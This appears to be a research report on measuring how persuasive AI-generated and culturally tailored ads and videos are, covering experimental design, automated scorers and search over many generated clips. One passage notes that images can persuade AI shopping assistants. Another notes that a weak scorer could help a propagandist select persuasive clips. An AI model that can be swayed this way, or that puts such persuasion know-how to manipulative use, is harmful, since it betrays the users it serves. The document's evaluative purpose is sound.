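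If an adapted ad changes both the language and the cultural values it appeals to, a test can't show which change worked. A student thesis, *Does adaptation in terms of language choice and cultural values* (2024), varied the two separately in emotional ads for German speakers. Ads in German increased intention to buy compared with ads in English, but adapting the ads to the audience's cultural values did not. German may have helped simply because it was easier to read.

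In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) used OpenAI's models to produce sets of ads that differed only in the race or gender of the main person. AI models then judged which ads were more persuasive, so the experiment doesn't show how human audiences would respond.

### Showing every version to every audience

Suppose audience A consists of long-established residents and audience B of residents born in Poland. The campaigners make version A, about protecting your house, for audience A and version B, about protecting your neighbours, for audience B. In a crossed design, the researcher randomly assigns people in each audience to version A, version B or no clip. The table gives each version's persuasive effect on each audience, in points, compared with people in the same audience who saw no clip.

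| | Version A | Version B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience A | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Audience B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Each audience moves 1 point more for its own version than for the other. The tailoring effect is the average of these two advantages:

$$\frac{(4-3)+(2-1)}{2} = 1 \text{ point}$$

The audiences also differ in how persuadable they are on this subject, by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points.

A cheaper study would show each audience only the version tailored to it, and would find effects of 4 points for audience A and 2 for audience B. A researcher might conclude that tailoring works twice as well for audience A, although both audiences gained 1 point from it. The study would find the same effects if tailoring did nothing and both versions moved audience A by 4 points and audience B by 2.

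Showing both versions to audience A alone doesn't solve the problem either. Version A would move that audience 1 point more than version B (4 versus 3), but it might be the better clip for everyone. If version A had moved audience B by 2 points and version B had moved it by 1, the tailoring effect would be [(4 − 3) + (1 − 2)] / 2, or zero.

The crossed design also reduces the role of luck in choosing clips. An unusually well-made clip raises support in both audiences, so its quality cancels out of the tailoring effect. But a clip's special appeal to one audience doesn't cancel out. For example, a clip might happen to show a street that Polish residents love. Researchers therefore still need several clips of each version.

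With $n$ people in each of the four groups that see a clip, and a standard deviation of $s$ after adjusting for earlier answers, the standard error of the tailoring effect is $s/\sqrt{n}$, if we ignore differences between clips. With $s$ = 15, a study needs about 1,800 people per group, or roughly 7,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point effect.

The 1-point difference is between the right version and the wrong one. But a campaign that doesn't tailor its message would normally show everyone one general clip, not a clip meant for somebody else. Suppose a general clip moves audience A by 3.8 points and audience B by 1.8. In a town where the audiences are equally large, its average effect is 2.8 points. The two tailored versions, each shown to its own audience, average 3 points, so tailoring adds only 0.2. A test meant to inform a judgement about uplift should therefore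 include the general clip.

### What advertising research found before generators

Advertising researchers have mostly studied individualism and collectivism, the degree to which a culture gives priority to personal goals or to those of the family and other groups. A well-known 1994 article on the subject by Sang-Pil Han and Sharon Shavitt grew out of Han's dissertation, *Individualism and collectivism* (1990), which used a crossed design with American and Korean participants.

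Americans found individualistic ads more persuasive whatever the product. Koreans found collectivistic ads more persuasive only when the viewers were highly involved or the product was "collectivistic". *The influence of culture on advertising effectiveness in China and the USA* similarly reports that individualistic appeals worked better in the United States than in China, that collectivistic appeals generally worked better in China, and that the type of product could change the result.

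In 2009, Jos Hornikx and Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of experiments that compared culturally adapted ads with unadapted ones. O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed the 67 results, from 6,755 participants, in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021). The average correlation between seeing an adapted ad and being persuaded was 0.073 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.029 to 0.118). This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, or 4.4 points on the flood-wall scale. The effect on a vote would probably be smaller, because people probably hold firmer opinions about a wall they would have to pay for than about the products in these ads.

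The effect also varies widely between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken's 95 per cent prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study is likely to fall, runs from −0.223 to 0.357, or from about −14 to 23 points on the flood-wall scale. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, roughly three in ten adapted ads would persuade people less than the unadapted version. Such variation isn't unusual. The prediction interval included both positive and negative values for 28 of the 30 message choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, including humour and storytelling. An updated meta-analysis of 25 years of experiments reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Cultural Value Adaptation in Advertising is Effective, But Not Dependable* (2023).

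Some of the variation is geographical. *The effectiveness of adapting advertising appeals to cultural values* reports that the 2009 analysis found the clearest benefit for ads adapted to individualism or collectivism, but that no such benefit has appeared in Europe. In *Adapting advertising appeals to individualism or collectivism*, Janssen and Hornikx (2019) tested Dutch participants with the materials from an earlier, highly successful experiment and found no effect on persuasion or liking.

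Nationality is also a crude guide to a person's values. In a second experiment, Han measured how individualistic each Korean participant was. The more individualistic participants tended to prefer individualistic ads, though Korean culture also seemed to influence their preferences. A campaign that sends the same "Polish" clip to every Polish-born voter will therefore misjudge many of them.

*The influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes* combined 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 participants. Appeals to emotion were more effective than appeals to beliefs in collectivistic societies, while the two were about equally effective in individualistic ones. How persuasive a frightening flood clip is compared with a factual one might therefore vary by country. But the countries differ in many ways besides collectivism, so the comparison doesn't establish that collectivism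 causes the difference.

### AI-made ads for Somali American teenagers

Few experiments have yet measured whether people respond better to culturally tailored AI video. *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* (Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson, 2026) reports one with 230 Somali Americans aged 11 to 19 in Minnesota. Each watched a one-minute video ad for an online programme about food advertising and nutrition. The researchers wrote the scripts with ChatGPT and made the videos with the editing app CapCut. Some participants saw an ad tailored to Somali American teenagers, and the others saw one resembling the health messages they usually see online. Both kinds had versions for younger and older teenagers.

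Cultural tailoring raised ratings of personal relevance by 0.23 points on a five-point scale and liking by 0.69 points on a nine-point scale. It raised intentions to use the programme by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, a result at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). Matching the ad to the viewer's age had no detectable effect. Tailoring also didn't increase the number of thoughts participants listed after watching, which is weak evidence against the idea that it works by making people think harder about a message.

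The ads differed in more than culture, however. The scripts for the typical ads used exaggerated language and testimonials, because teenagers in focus groups had described such messages. Those for the tailored ads gave evidence for their claims and used motivational language. Teenagers of any background might prefer an ad with evidence to an exaggerated one. Showing all the ads to a second group, such as other teenagers in Minnesota, would have helped separate the effect of cultural fit from the effect of a better script.

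Simenec and colleagues found some evidence that culture mattered, since tailoring had a larger effect on intentions among participants who identified more strongly as Somali. But they looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, and few participants scored low on Somali identity (the average was 3.84 out of 4). They also measured intentions, not actual sign-ups. Because they made both kinds of ad with AI, the experiment measures the effect of tailoring, not any advantage over human-made ads.

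The experiment is more informative about cost. A graduate student with moderate video skills made the ads in two months with the help of two undergraduates and two teenage advisers, who received $50 each. A small organisation or a small propaganda operation could afford that.

At least one team has used a crossed design with AI-generated text. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) describes an experiment in which Japanese and American participants write emails with a direct AI draft, an indirect AI draft, or no draft. The researchers predicted that a draft would change people's writing more when its style did not match their culture, because their usual style would be further from the draft's. The experiment measures how people write rather than what they believe, but a test of video could use the same design.

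### Pictures that look right to local people

Much more research has examined whether generators depict cultures accurately. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) used 983 prompts about everyday life in ten countries, such as greeting an elder in India or praying at home in Iran. Four image generators produced 3,637 pictures, and three people from the relevant country rated each one. The raters considered both what the prompt stated and what a local person would expect. A picture of a Hindu wedding might show the bride and groom exchanging vows but leave out the sacred fire and the priest.

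Raters gave pictures less than full marks for matching the prompt in 44 per cent of ratings. Pictures missed explicit expectations in about 30 per cent of all ratings. The abstract's figure of 68 per cent is a share of the imperfect ratings only (0.44 × 0.68 ≈ 0.30). By the same calculation, pictures missed unstated expectations in about 22 per cent of all ratings. Raters called 10 to 16 per cent of each generator's pictures stereotypical, most often for Japan and Iran. The generators date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

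A related task is image transcreation, adapting an existing picture to another culture while keeping its purpose. In *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?* (2024), an adaptation succeeded if it stayed in the same category as the original, such as food, and became more relevant to the target country. The best pipeline succeeded for 5 per cent of pictures for Nigeria and 30 per cent for Japan. One attempt to adapt a counting worksheet for Japan only changed the cherries to a red like that of the Japanese flag. *Towards Automatic Evaluation for Image Transcreation* (2024) found that software also has difficulty scoring cultural relevance.

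Some tests of cultural fit reward stereotypes. In *Where Culture Fades* (2025), 50 people chose which of 15 cultures each generated picture showed, or answered "uncertain". A generator that put the Eiffel Tower in every French scene would score well on this test.

Aghazadeh and Kovashka built a system that reuses cultural symbols from existing ads. Its pictures for France, China and the United Arab Emirates include the Eiffel Tower, dragons and a crescent. The system's pictures scored 0.81 on an automated measure of how well they matched the target country, up from 0.63 with the basic generator, but the score for conveying the ad's message fell from 0.78 to 0.69. Human reviewers also judged the new system's pictures better at showing the target country. These results don't measure whether the ads persuaded anyone, and Aghazadeh and Kovashka warn against exaggerating cultural symbols.

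An accurate picture isn't necessarily persuasive. Getting every detail of the Polish kitchen right in the flood clip, for example, doesn't give viewers a reason to vote for the wall. Viewers can also be persuaded by an inaccurate picture, especially if they don't know the culture it shows. Even people from the country depicted may not mind stereotypes much. In CulturalFrames, raters' overall scores for a picture correlated strongly with how well it matched the prompt (0.68) but only weakly with whether they thought it stereotypical (−0.21).

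Accuracy could still affect persuasion indirectly. If the Polish on a shop sign is nonsense, residents may conclude that the campaign doesn't know or care about them. A researcher can test this by randomly assigning Polish speakers to see the clip with a correct or garbled sign, then comparing their support for the wall.

### Comparing answers across countries

When audiences speak different languages, the questions can cause as many problems as the clips. Researchers often check the translation by having a second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translate the questionnaire back into the first language. Differences between the original and this version reveal some errors, but a literal translation can pass the check and still sound odd or carry a different tone. Language also complicates the crossed design, because residents who don't speak Polish can't follow a Polish clip. The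 researcher can avoid this by producing both appeals in both languages and assigning each person to an appeal in a language they understand.

People also use rating scales differently. In CulturalFrames, raters in Asian countries tended to give lower scores, even for image quality. The generators may have made worse pictures for those countries, or the raters may have been stricter. It's impossible to tell which from the data, because raters judged only pictures of their own country. The same problem arises when each audience sees only its own version. If everyone had also rated the same few dozen pictures, the researchers could have estimated how strict each country's raters were.

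Researchers use tests of measurement invariance to check whether a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. A simple version of the underlying model is

$$x = \nu + \lambda\eta + e$$

Here $x$ is a person's answer, $\eta$ is the attitude the question is meant to measure and $e$ is random error. $\nu$ is a group's tendency to give high or low answers regardless of attitude, and $\lambda$ is how much the answer changes when the attitude changes by one unit. The tests check whether the same questions belong together in every group (configural invariance), whether $\lambda$ is equal across groups (metric invariance) and whether $\nu$ is equal too (scalar invariance).

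Comparing average support for the wall between two audiences requires all three. Comparing persuasive effects requires less, because each effect is a difference between two randomly assigned groups from the same audience. Both groups have the same $\nu$, so it cancels out, but $\lambda$ does not.

Suppose audience B avoids the ends of the scale, so that it reports a change of 1 point where audience A would report 2. Its measured effects of 1 and 2 would then correspond to 2 and 4 on audience A's scale. The tailoring effect would be half of (4 − 3) + (4 − 2), or 1.5 points instead of 1, and the gap in persuadability would shrink from 2 points to 0.5. Each audience would still respond better to its own version, but most of the apparent difference between the audiences would be due to how they use the scale.

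Testing metric invariance requires several questions about the wall, because with a single rating from 0 to 100, researchers cannot tell whether audiences differ in their attitudes or in how they use the scale. Dividing each audience's effect by its own standard deviation is a poor substitute, because an audience whose members disagree more would look less persuadable. Counting petition signatures avoids rating scales, but signing may feel riskier or more routine in one community than in another. DeepMind's comparison of three countries has this weakness as well as those described earlier.

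Local reviewers can catch many of these problems before the study begins. For nine of their ten countries, Nayak and colleagues accepted only raters who were nationals of the country, were born there, had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there. Even these raters often disagreed about how well pictures matched the prompt. Their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so a study needs more than one reviewer. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) describes a slower approach in which participants write prompts about their own culture, judge the resulting pictures alone and then discuss them in a workshop. The discussion can reveal why people object to a picture, which an average score does not show.

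Reviewers can also bias a test of tailoring. If Polish reviewers spend a week improving version B while nobody reviews version A, version B may win because it is better made, not because it is tailored. Both versions should get equal attention from reviewers who know the intended audience. Reviewers should judge only whether a clip is intelligible, accurate and inoffensive, because its persuasiveness has to be measured in the experiment.

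### Ads made for one person

A generator can also tailor a message to an individual, though most of the evidence concerns text. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported four studies with 1,788 participants in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalised messages.

Later work on politics found less evidence that tailoring helps. Also in 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 use participants' personal details to write political messages for them in real time. These messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for messages written without the details. The difference could be due to chance, but the results suggest that tailoring is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about 1 point. In a published reply, Jacob Teeny and Matz argued that researchers should ask when personalisation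 helps rather than whether it does. Demographic details may also be less useful than a psychological profile. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* later found that personalisation mattered less than how developers trained and prompted the model.

*How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments and found that personalised ads were generally more effective than generic ones. Much of this research doesn't test personalised images. The first study in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), for example, used identical images and varied only the text. *PVP* (2025) found that viewers' psychological characteristics affected how persuasive they rated an image, but it did not measure whether the images changed their behaviour.

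Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, tested personalised AI video with an Indian company that sells eco-friendly household products. They randomly assigned 21,328 of its customers to receive one of three ads on WhatsApp. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) describes the method. The company's brand ambassador recorded 10 to 15 minutes of video, and software turned it into a talking avatar. One group received a video in which the avatar greeted each customer by name and suggested products based on their past purchases. A second group received a personalised image with text, and a third received a generic video. The marketing team controlled what the avatar said.

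The personalised videos had a click-through rate 9.4 percentage points higher than the personalised images and 6.5 points higher than the generic video. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* reports these differences as "9.4% higher" and "6.5% higher", which would be much smaller effects. If 10 per cent of people clicked on the images, a 9.4 per cent increase would raise the rate to 10.9 per cent, while an increase of 9.4 percentage points would raise it to 19.4 per cent.

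This is strong evidence that the personalised videos got more clicks. The sample was large, and the ads went directly to the assigned customers, so no auction could affect who saw which ad. The cause of the extra clicks is less clear, because customers heard their own name and also received a relevant suggestion, and either might have been enough. Subtracting one result from the other puts the generic video 2.9 points ahead of the personalised image, so the video format seems to have mattered at least as much as personalisation. Each customer saw only one ad, and Kapoor and Kumar warn that the advantage may fade once an avatar that says the customer's name is no longer a novelty. They also did not show that the extra clicks led to extra sales.

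Their cost estimates also depend on what they compare the AI videos with. They calculate that 10,000 personalised videos featuring a celebrity would cost about $13 each with AI, including a fee of about $120,000 for the celebrity, and $120 each without AI. But few companies would pay a celebrity to record 10,000 separate greetings. More realistically, they would make one generic video, for which the celebrity might charge much the same fee. Personalisation would then add at most $1 per customer to the cost and bring 6.5 more clicks per hundred customers, or about $15 per extra click. An extra click may be worth that much to a bank selling mortgages but not to a company selling dishwashing liquid.

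The flood wall campaigners could show each resident a clip of their own street under water. A researcher can test this by adapting the crossed design to pair residents from different streets and randomly assign each pair to see their own clips or swap them. Each clip is then equally likely to reach its intended viewer or the other resident, so differences in quality between clips won't favour either group. The clips shouldn't mention names, because hearing a stranger's name would irritate people and make personalisation look more effective than it is.

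A third group should see the ordinary clip of the high street. If residents move 3 points after seeing their own street, 1 point after seeing someone else's and 2.5 points after seeing the high street, personalisation adds half a point over the ordinary clip. Personalisation could also make the clip less persuasive. Zaino cites research by Gartner finding that almost half of customers consider personalised messages irrelevant or intrusive, and residents who see their own front door under water may wonder how the campaign got the picture.

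## Automated scoring and the search for the most persuasive version

If the flood-wall campaigners made a clip for every street, in two languages and with five narrators, they would soon have more versions than they could test on people. Making 1,000 clips would cost only about $1,000, but testing them would take 225,000 viewers. This assumes the same 15-point standard deviation as earlier, which means that measuring viewers' average support after one clip with a standard error of 1 point takes 225 viewers.

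Evaluators have the same problem, and would like to use software instead of human viewers. A developer could run an automated scorer overnight on every new version of a generator. The scorer could also rate a fake confession by the mayor without anyone seeing it who might believe it. Researchers use three kinds of scorer.

| Kind of scorer | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on human ratings | A picture or clip, sometimes with its message and facts about the viewer | The rating a person would probably give |
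| Multimodal model (a language model that also accepts pictures, sound or video) acting as a judge | A picture or clip, with written instructions | A score, or a choice between two versions |
| Simulated audience | A picture or clip, with descriptions of many imaginary viewers | A click or an opinion from each one, which the researcher averages |

Research on persuasive text already uses trained scorers and simulated listeners, as *Ψ-Bench* (2026) describes, alongside human experts.

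### Predictors trained on ratings

The dataset released with *PVP* contains 28,454 pictures that promote 596 everyday behaviours, such as not smoking or doing yoga every morning. Some came from OpenAI's DALL-E and some from Google image search. Four people rated how strongly each picture motivated them, from 0 to 10. In total, 2,521 Koreans gave ratings and filled in questionnaires about their personality and values. The researchers then trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict a rating from the message, a written description of the picture and the viewer's values.

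The trained model's predictions correlated at 0.25 with people's ratings. GPT-4o, which saw the pictures but had no special training, reached 0.19. Both models date from 2024, so a current one may well do better. Information about the viewer helped very little, since the trained model reached 0.23 without it. The trained model's typical error was 3.4 points. If the ratings had been spread evenly from 0 to 10, always answering 5 would have given a typical error of about 3.2, so the predictions are no use for estimating one person's rating, though they may help to rank pictures.

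A correlation of 0.25 with individual ratings is stronger than it sounds, because people's tastes differ. If two people's ratings of the same picture correlated at only 0.25, even perfect predictions of each picture's true average rating would correlate with individual ratings at just 0.5. But the test was easy in one respect. The researchers held back one rating of each picture for testing and trained the model on others, so the training data included the test pictures and other ratings by the same people. They report that the model also performed well on unseen messages.

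The ratings are a bigger problem. Pictures urging people to slow down near pedestrians averaged 8.19, while pictures urging them to do squats averaged 1.70. People who already practised a behaviour gave higher ratings than those who didn't (5.0 against 4.3), even though they needed less persuading. A scorer could therefore reach a respectable correlation across messages by recognising popular advice, without being able to tell which of two pictures persuades better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that ratings of a message's effectiveness may overestimate its real success.

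Commercial predictors have more data. Sheridan and Howard's *AI in Advertising Research* describes one that Ipsos trained on about 18,000 ads and people's responses to them in its own copy tests. Software breaks each ad down into more than 1,000 features, such as colours, faces and spoken words. Ipsos adds its own features, including how unusual the ad is for its type of product and a language model's description of its humour and emotion. Within minutes, the predictor estimates how the ad would score in a human test.

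Ipsos's own features made the predictions up to 19 per cent more accurate for some scores, and the language model's descriptions added a further 5 per cent for some. Sheridan and Howard don't give the accuracy before these improvements, so readers can't tell whether the final predictions are good. The predictor also estimates the results of a human test rather than sales. If its predictions correlated at 0.6 with the test results, and the test results correlated at 0.5 with sales, the predictions would correlate at about 0.3 with sales, assuming unrelated errors.

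Sheridan and Howard acknowledge that a model trained on past ads can undervalue a new idea, and that an early version of theirs was less accurate on the most creative ads. Such a model can also overrate an ad for a brand that has just been in the news for a faulty product. They report that screening ads with the predictor is better than doing no research but worse than testing on people. Ipsos sells both services, but it is plausible that testing on people works better, because a predictor trained on last year's ads has no data on recent events such as a flood last week.

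### Models asked to judge

Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2024), in *CAP*, used two models to score generated advertising pictures. A multimodal model describes the picture, and a language model then scores the description from 0 to 5 on seven questions, such as how well the picture suits its audience and how original it is. The final score is the average of these scores plus a measure of whether the picture conveys the intended reason to act.

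To check the judge, Aghazadeh and Kovashka recruited 56 people and had two of them compare each of 60 pairs of generated pictures. Agreement between the judge and people on the seven questions ranged from −0.15 to 0.25, where 0 is chance. Yet the combined score agreed at 0.80 with people's choice of the more persuasive picture. Aghazadeh and Kovashka suggest that errors on the separate questions cancel out.

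That can happen, but the pairs were also unusually easy to tell apart. In each one, the generator made one picture from a bare message ("I should drink this because…") and the other from a detailed ad description written by a language model. The judge may have done little more than detect which picture came from the detailed description. A campaign needs to choose between two pictures that were both made from careful instructions, and these 60 pairs don't show whether the judge could help with that.

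### A pipeline with its own critics

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogenPVG*, presented a pipeline in September 2026 that turns a topic and a stance into a finished persuasive video. It has four stages:

1. Argument reasoning, in which a model searches the web for evidence and builds arguments from it.
2. Storyboard planning, which divides the arguments into chapters and shots and gives each chapter an emotion.
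3. Asset creation, which generates pictures, animates them and adds a voice and music.
4. Post-editing, which adds captions and on-screen text.

At every stage, GPT-5.4 writes a draft, GPT-4o criticises it, and GPT-5.4 revises it. The design follows the elaboration likelihood model. In the first stage, the critic checks evidence and logic, for viewers who think hard about the message. In later stages, the critics check clarity and emotion, for viewers who give it less thought.

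Xiao and colleagues took 36 messages from the PVP dataset and made videos for and against each one, which gave 72 goals. They compared their pipeline, CogenPVG, with two story-video systems, a commercial service that assembles stock footage, and two simplified versions of CogenPVG. Thirty-six native Chinese speakers compared 360 pairs of videos, each pair twice, and preferred CogenPVG's video to every rival's more often than the reverse. The margin was widest against the story system Anim-Director (79 per cent to 9) and narrowest against a version in which a single agent ran all the stages (49 to 22).

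Viewers also rated their agreement with each video's position from 1 to 5 before and after watching. Separately, the researchers prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a lay viewer with a given starting opinion. The table shows the average shift among people and Gemini's reported shift when prompted to start from neutral.

| System | People | AI judge, starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CogenPVG | 0.60 | 1.59 |
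| One agent running every stage | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| No argument stage and no critics | 0.35 | 1.44 |
| VideoGen (stock footage) | 0.26 | 1.01 |
| MM-StoryAgent | 0.24 | 1.23 |
| Anim-Director | 0.13 | 1.10 |

A shift of 0.60 on this scale corresponds to 15 points out of 100, far more than a professional political ad achieves. But every group watched a video, so the figure includes any change that viewers made because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Comparing one system with another removes much of this problem, and CogenPVG leads the single-agent version by 0.16. Each system had 144 ratings, and if individual shifts had a standard deviation of 1 point and were independent, the 95 per cent interval for this lead would run from about −0.07 to 0.39. The lead over Anim-Director is much less likely to be due to chance. The experiment didn't compare CogenPVG with human-made films,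 so it doesn't measure whether the system is more persuasive than human production.

The AI judge ranked the top three systems in the same order as people did but greatly exaggerated the shifts. Every topic appeared with both stances, so viewers should have started near the middle of the scale on average. For any audience balanced around the middle, the judge's figures for CogenPVG imply a shift of about 1.6 points, more than two and a half times what people reported.

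The judge was less reliable on how much each part of the pipeline contributed. Both people and the judge rated the full pipeline's videos as the most persuasive. Xiao and colleagues also tested versions with only one of the two kinds of critic and a version with neither. People rated the videos made with no critics as more persuasive than those made with only one kind, but the judge rated them the least persuasive. A developer who relied on the judge to choose between one kind of critic and none would therefore have chosen the version that people found less persuasive. The judge also rated the full pipeline's videos as the least memorable of the four versions, while people rated them the most memorable.

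### Models as the audience

*MMPERSUADE* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 62,160 generated images and 4,756 videos to test whether such material persuades AI models, so its results don't directly show how well a generator persuades people. In 450 scripted scenarios, six models played someone making a decision, such as which coffee shop to choose or whether to believe a false claim. Pictures and video generally persuaded the models more than text alone. In sales conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.28 with text and 0.45 with pictures or video, on a scale from 0 to 1 where earlier and stronger agreement scores higher.

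This result matters to anyone who lets an AI assistant shop for them, since a seller could use pictures to persuade the assistant. It isn't evidence about how people respond, and Wittenberg and colleagues found that video was only slightly more persuasive to people than a transcript. The models' responses also depended on their role. GPT-4o's gain from pictures and video was 0.15 when it played a character and about zero (−0.01) when it acted as an assistant that had to respect the user's stated preference.

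Simulated audiences are models playing roles, so they could be just as sensitive to instructions. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, compared one with a real Google campaign for a jelly product. The campaign had 974,423 impressions and 3,578 clicks in a week across five groups of consumers. For every impression, they asked the small model GPT-5 nano whether someone of that age, sex, income and family status would click. With the best prompt, its predictions of daily clicks per group were off by 26 per cent on average.

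More information often made the predictions worse. Adding an occupation and a personality increased the error. When the prompt included those details and a typical click-through rate, the predictions were off by about 110 clicks per group per day, when the average number of clicks was only 102. Even rewording a hint without changing its content affected accuracy.

The best-performing prompt included a hint that younger adults ignore ads more than older adults do, which happened to be true of this campaign. Choi and colleagues chose this prompt after comparing many on the same data, so its error would probably be larger on a new campaign. They tested whether the model could predict how often different groups click, which is a different skill from picking the more effective of two ads.

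Simulated participants have done somewhat better at predicting the direction of an effect. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that simulated responses shifted in the same direction as people's in three foreign-policy experiments, though the size of the shift could differ. They recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people, a limited use that the evidence supports.

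In *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, Kang (2025) proves that when pipelines compete by submitting clips for scoring, replacing the human viewers with simulated ones is equivalent, from the pipelines' side, to changing the human audience, such as by moving the test from New York to Jakarta. This holds if each pipeline sees only the overall score, and if that score depends only on the clip and not on which pipeline made it. The proof guarantees a well-defined contest, but it doesn't support a larger role for simulated viewers, because the clip that wins with them may lose with human viewers. Adding more simulated viewers makes it easier to tell two clips apart, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

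### Steering a generator with scores

A campaigner can use scores to discard weak clips, or feed them back as criticism, as CogenPVG does. A campaigner can also change the generator itself. In *Automated Alignment*, Jansen, Heitmann and colleagues collected 543 car ads from the internet, erased the text and had people rate each ad for attention, interest, liking and intention to buy, with at least five ratings per ad. They then trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on the best-rated ads and on photographs of an electric car, the Polestar 3. After that, they could request an appealing ad for the car by putting a short code in the prompt, without describing the scene.

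In the first test, 571 people with driving licences rated real and generated ads from 1 to 7. Ads from the model trained on all four ratings scored 4.68 for attention, against 3.43 for Polestar's own ads. The gap in intention to buy was smaller (4.15 against 3.66) and could be due to chance. Training for a particular goal made no detectable difference, since ads generated after training on attention ratings attracted no more attention than those generated after training on interest ratings. The model seems to have learned to make ads more attractive in general, rather than learning separate ways to achieve each goal.

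Jansen and colleagues also tried prompting without training. They had software describe the best-rated ads and used the descriptions as prompts for the ordinary generator. The trained model's pictures scored much higher on intention to buy, 4.54 to 3.33. However, the descriptions came from ads for various makes, so the two sets of pictures may have shown different cars. That could have affected the scores, because people were asked whether they would buy the car in the picture.

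The journal version, *Picture perfect* (Heitmann, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), reports that such training can also serve several goals at once or a specific audience. All these results come from ratings. Daviet and Nishimura's system at least learned from real clicks, selecting pictures by their performance on Instagram.

The PVP researchers trained a model to write descriptions of persuasive pictures and graded the descriptions with their own automated scorer, with no people involved in either step. The trained model averaged 4.77 and GPT-4o 4.45. But the same human ratings had shaped both the trained model and the scorer, and nobody showed the results to viewers, so the trained model's higher score may mean only that it reproduces whatever the scorer rates highly.

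### The best of a hundred

Jansen and colleagues compared the top-scoring ads as well as the averages. The best generated ad scored 6.00 and the best real one 5.57, with about ten ratings each. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so an average of ten has a standard error of roughly half a point on any one question. An ad can therefore come top partly because its raters happened to be generous. Luck doesn't obviously favour the generated ads, since only 50 of them competed against 509 real ones, but both top ads would probably score lower with a new audience.

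The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the flood clips. Suppose the campaigners make 100 versions that raise support by 2 points on average, with true effects that vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 point. They measure each version with an error that also has a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent winner looks 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 points better than average. Half the variance in the measurements is luck, and so is half the winner's expected lead:

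$$3.5 \times \frac{1^2}{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

The campaigners would believe the clip had an effect of 5.5 points when its true effect was about 3.8. To measure the true effect, they would have to test the clip again on people whose answers played no part in choosing it. Combining the new answers with the old ones would bring back some of the luck that inflated the first estimate.

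The real lead depends on how many versions they try, and even more on how much the versions truly differ. In the table, the measurement error is always 1 point.

| Versions tested | Spread of true effects | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The last two rows use the spreads that Hewitt and colleagues estimated for professional ads in 2020. If generated clips differ as little as those ads did, nearly all of the winner's lead is luck and the search is hardly worth paying for. If they differ more, which is plausible for unselected output, a test that shows people randomly chosen clips understates what a well-funded user can achieve. In the example, such a test would measure an effect of 2 points, while a user who could pay for 22,500 viewers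 would find a clip with an effect of 3.8 points.

Even a weak scorer can reduce the number of viewers needed to find a persuasive clip. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.25 with true effects, which have a standard deviation of 1 point. Generating 1,000 clips and choosing the one with the highest score would gain about 0.8 points without any viewers. Using the scorer to pick 100 of the 1,000 to test on people would raise the winner's real lead from 1.8 points to about 2.1. A scorer too crude for a developer to measure how persuasive a generator is could therefore still be useful to a propagandist. However, none of the studies here has established a correlation of 0.25 with real effects, since PVP's figure is for ratings.

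### Validating a scorer

The natural way to test an automated scorer is to run it on clips whose persuasive effects researchers have already measured in randomised experiments, and compare its scores with those effects. The scorer's training data should not include those clips or others on the same topics. The test should also include new audiences, because a scorer trained on Korean ratings may fail in Poland, and new generators, because a scorer trained on old output may mistake sharper pictures for more persuasive ones. The features that made ads persuasive in Hewitt and colleagues' archive changed between elections, so a scorer could do well on ads from the elections in its training data and fail two years later.

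Scores have to agree with measured effects among clips on the same topic, or they may only reflect how popular each cause is. Chance error in the measured effects also limits how close that agreement can be. If the true effects and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, even a perfect scorer would show a correlation of only 0.71. An observed correlation of 0.35 would then imply a true one of about 0.5. A researcher needs about 120 clips to reliably distinguish an observed correlation of 0.25 from zero. At 225 viewers per clip, that is 27,000 people, though one such study could check many scorers.

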